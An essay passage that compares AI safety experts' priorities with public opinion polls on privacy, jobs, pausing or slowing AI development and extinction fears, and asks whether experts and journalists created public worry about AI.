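People's everyday concerns are different. In an April 2026 poll of American voters, 63% thought AI hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped, while 56% thought it hurt job creation and 21% thought it helped (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of adults opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. In the same survey, 28% worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Since 30% of the sample weren't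 working, that is about 40% of those who were.

| Subject | Safety agenda | Public | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Independent tests, audits and evaluators | 86% want independent safety standards | Agree |
| Misuse | Tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | 52% fear it more than autonomous agents | Agree that it matters |
| Pace | Slow down, or for some advocates stop | 47% want to slow down, 30% to stop | Mostly agree |
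| Human control | A central aim | About 8 in 10 call it highly important | Agree on the aim, differ on its rank |
| Jobs | Usually secondary | About 8 in 10 want to protect workers | Differ on their rank |
| Privacy and data centres | Mostly left to others | Widespread opposition | Safety specialists have no shared position |
| AI that improves itself | Limits on its speed | Pollsters seldom ask | No clear public view |

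Safety experts and the public differ over jobs only in emphasis. Amodei lists economic disruption among AI's main risks, alongside loss of control and misuse. Labow reports that in the poll by the Associated Press and NORC, protecting American workers was about as popular a priority for the government as keeping AI under human control. So most people who want one must also want the other.

Safety experts and the public differ more on how urgent the problem is. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll in which 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Only about 2% of voters did both, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. The title goes too far in saying that the other 25% don't care, because people can care about issues outside their top two.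 But hardly any safety specialist who expected AI to end humanity would rank it so low.

### Slowing, pausing and banning

The company leaders' call for slower development matches the most popular answer in the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, which was to slow down rather than stop. Pollsters have found more support for a pause with other questions. In *Politico*'s poll that month, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing its development outright, according to Landymore. Agreement was 58% among Harris voters and 44% among Trump voters.

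Some experts and lawmakers want to go further than the companies. In October 2025, Hinton, Bengio and many others signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The bill from Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence permanently.

Amodei rejects both stopping and pausing as "infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, wants AI's benefits in medicine and elsewhere, and thinks companies can build it safely. The fear of authoritarian states also counts against his own plan for a slowdown, because a rival that ignored the slowdown could catch up, just as it could during a pause. His plan also eventually requires the United States to coordinate with China. A complete stop might even be easier to verify than a slowdown, since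 inspectors would only have to find out whether anyone was training a large model. Amodei could reply that countries are more likely to accept a slowdown, and have less reason to cheat on it, because they would give up less.

Amodei also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. He writes that models were then so weak that studying their behaviour to make later ones safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument against pausing to do alignment research on the models of 2023. But he also wants more time for the public to debate how to use AI, and governments could have used extra time for that in 2023 too.

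### Did experts come round to an old public fear?

Experts' public statements moved closer to what some lay people had been saying since at least 2000. In 2009, the chairs of the AAAI panel reported scepticism about large-scale loss of control. In 2015, they signed a letter asking for safety research, and in 2023, many of the field's leaders warned about extinction.

Surveys of AI researchers show a smaller change. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and several colleagues asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences about the long-run effects of advanced AI. Each time, the median researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. But the share who wanted society to prioritize safety research more rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022. Most of the 2022 respondents answered months before ChatGPT's release.

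There is also little sign that the public persuaded the experts. Hinton said in 2023 that he had changed his mind because AI was improving much faster than he had expected. Amodei points to the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and to AI's growing ability to improve itself. Lay people in 2000 could not have given these reasons, since nothing of the kind had happened.

The best example of a lay fear becoming an expert one is the Singularity Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, an amateur worried about superhuman AI, helped turn that worry into a field of research. He was an unusual member of the public who kept his own fear as he became an expert, so his case doesn't show experts adopting the public's fear.

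### Did experts and journalists create the fear?

Some critics think that experts and journalists talked the public into fearing AI. According to Brauner and colleagues, Neri and Cozman argued in 2019 that experts' statements can raise awareness of threats such as extinction, and this awareness may come more from what experts say than from anything AI has done. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Amodei of spreading doomsday fears that conveniently hurt his competitors. But it also summarises his message to the public as "Your fears are fully justified", which makes sense only if people were already afraid.

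The 2023 warnings can't explain the rise in worry between Monmouth's 2015 and 2023 polls, because Monmouth finished the second poll about two months before the pause letter. The 2014 warnings by Hawking and Musk are harder to rule out, because both polls came after them and don't show how many people were worried before. The fear is older than these warnings. Slashdot readers were discussing it in 2000, and the *Terminator* films had been popular since 1984.

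Public opinion after the 2023 warnings is also evidence against a strong and lasting effect. Britons became more likely to name AI as a cause of extinction around the time of the extinction statement. But in the United States, YouGov's measure of concern fell for more than a year and a half, even though the signatories never withdrew their warning. Expert warnings may raise concern for a while, until people get used to them.

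The public wanted slower development before company leaders called for it. In December 2025, nine months before the call, Fox News found majorities of every group of voters urging caution. General opinion also hardly moved around the time of the call, judging by a question about good and harm in daily life that the Quinnipiac University Poll asked in March and September 2026. No pollster seems to have asked the same question about extinction or loss of control just before and just after the call, so the call may have changed those fears without the polls showing it.

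Experiments provide more direct evidence, but only of short-term effects. In a study the University of Zurich described in 2025, Hoes and Gilardi showed headlines to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some read about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about present harms such as discrimination and false information, and others about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about present harms. This counts against a common complaint that talk of extinction helps companies by distracting people from the damage AI is already doing. Such talk could still distract legislators, who have limited time and may prefer a dramatic problem.

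Other tests found modest effects or no clear effect. The Harvard event made willing listeners somewhat more worried. Hou and colleagues' experiment was inconclusive about whether warnings changed views on losing control. YouGov's concern figure stayed the same when the pollster removed a sentence about people's fears and made other changes. Experts and journalists have probably made the fear more common and more respectable, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that they created it.

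### One conclusion, several reasons

People can agree that AI should advance more slowly while worrying about different problems. Amodei wants time to study current models and make later ones safer, without giving up companies' commercial advantage or America's lead. A worker who expects AI to take her job wants time to find another one. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) supports regulation because companies racing for customers and investors will build whatever pays best. Karpf agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous, but does not want the industry to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wanted to slow.

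The public seems to share much of Karpf's distrust, judging by the September Quinnipiac University Poll. But distrusting companies doesn't always mean wanting the government to take over. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 61% chose some part of government (26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president), but the technology industry was the most popular single answer, at 28%.

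The company leaders' self-interest is a reason to check their proposals closely, especially any rule that would be harder for a new company to meet than for Anthropic, but it doesn't show that their warnings are false. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" and left the industry a few days before Amodei's essay. After leaving, he had no competitor to hold back. Most Americans don't seem to think the warnings are just publicity either. Landymore reports that 26% of respondents in *Politico*'s poll called them a marketing stunt.

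Experts and the public probably reached the same conclusion for different reasons, rather than one side simply following the other, but this explanation exaggerates the difference between them. Many ordinary people also fear extinction, and safety specialists have jobs and private lives too. The difference in reasons would matter most if safety research succeeded. If independent evaluators showed that a powerful new system reliably obeyed orders and shut down when told to, Amodei's main reason for going slowly would be much weaker, but a worker whose job the system could do would have as much reason as before to want it delayed.
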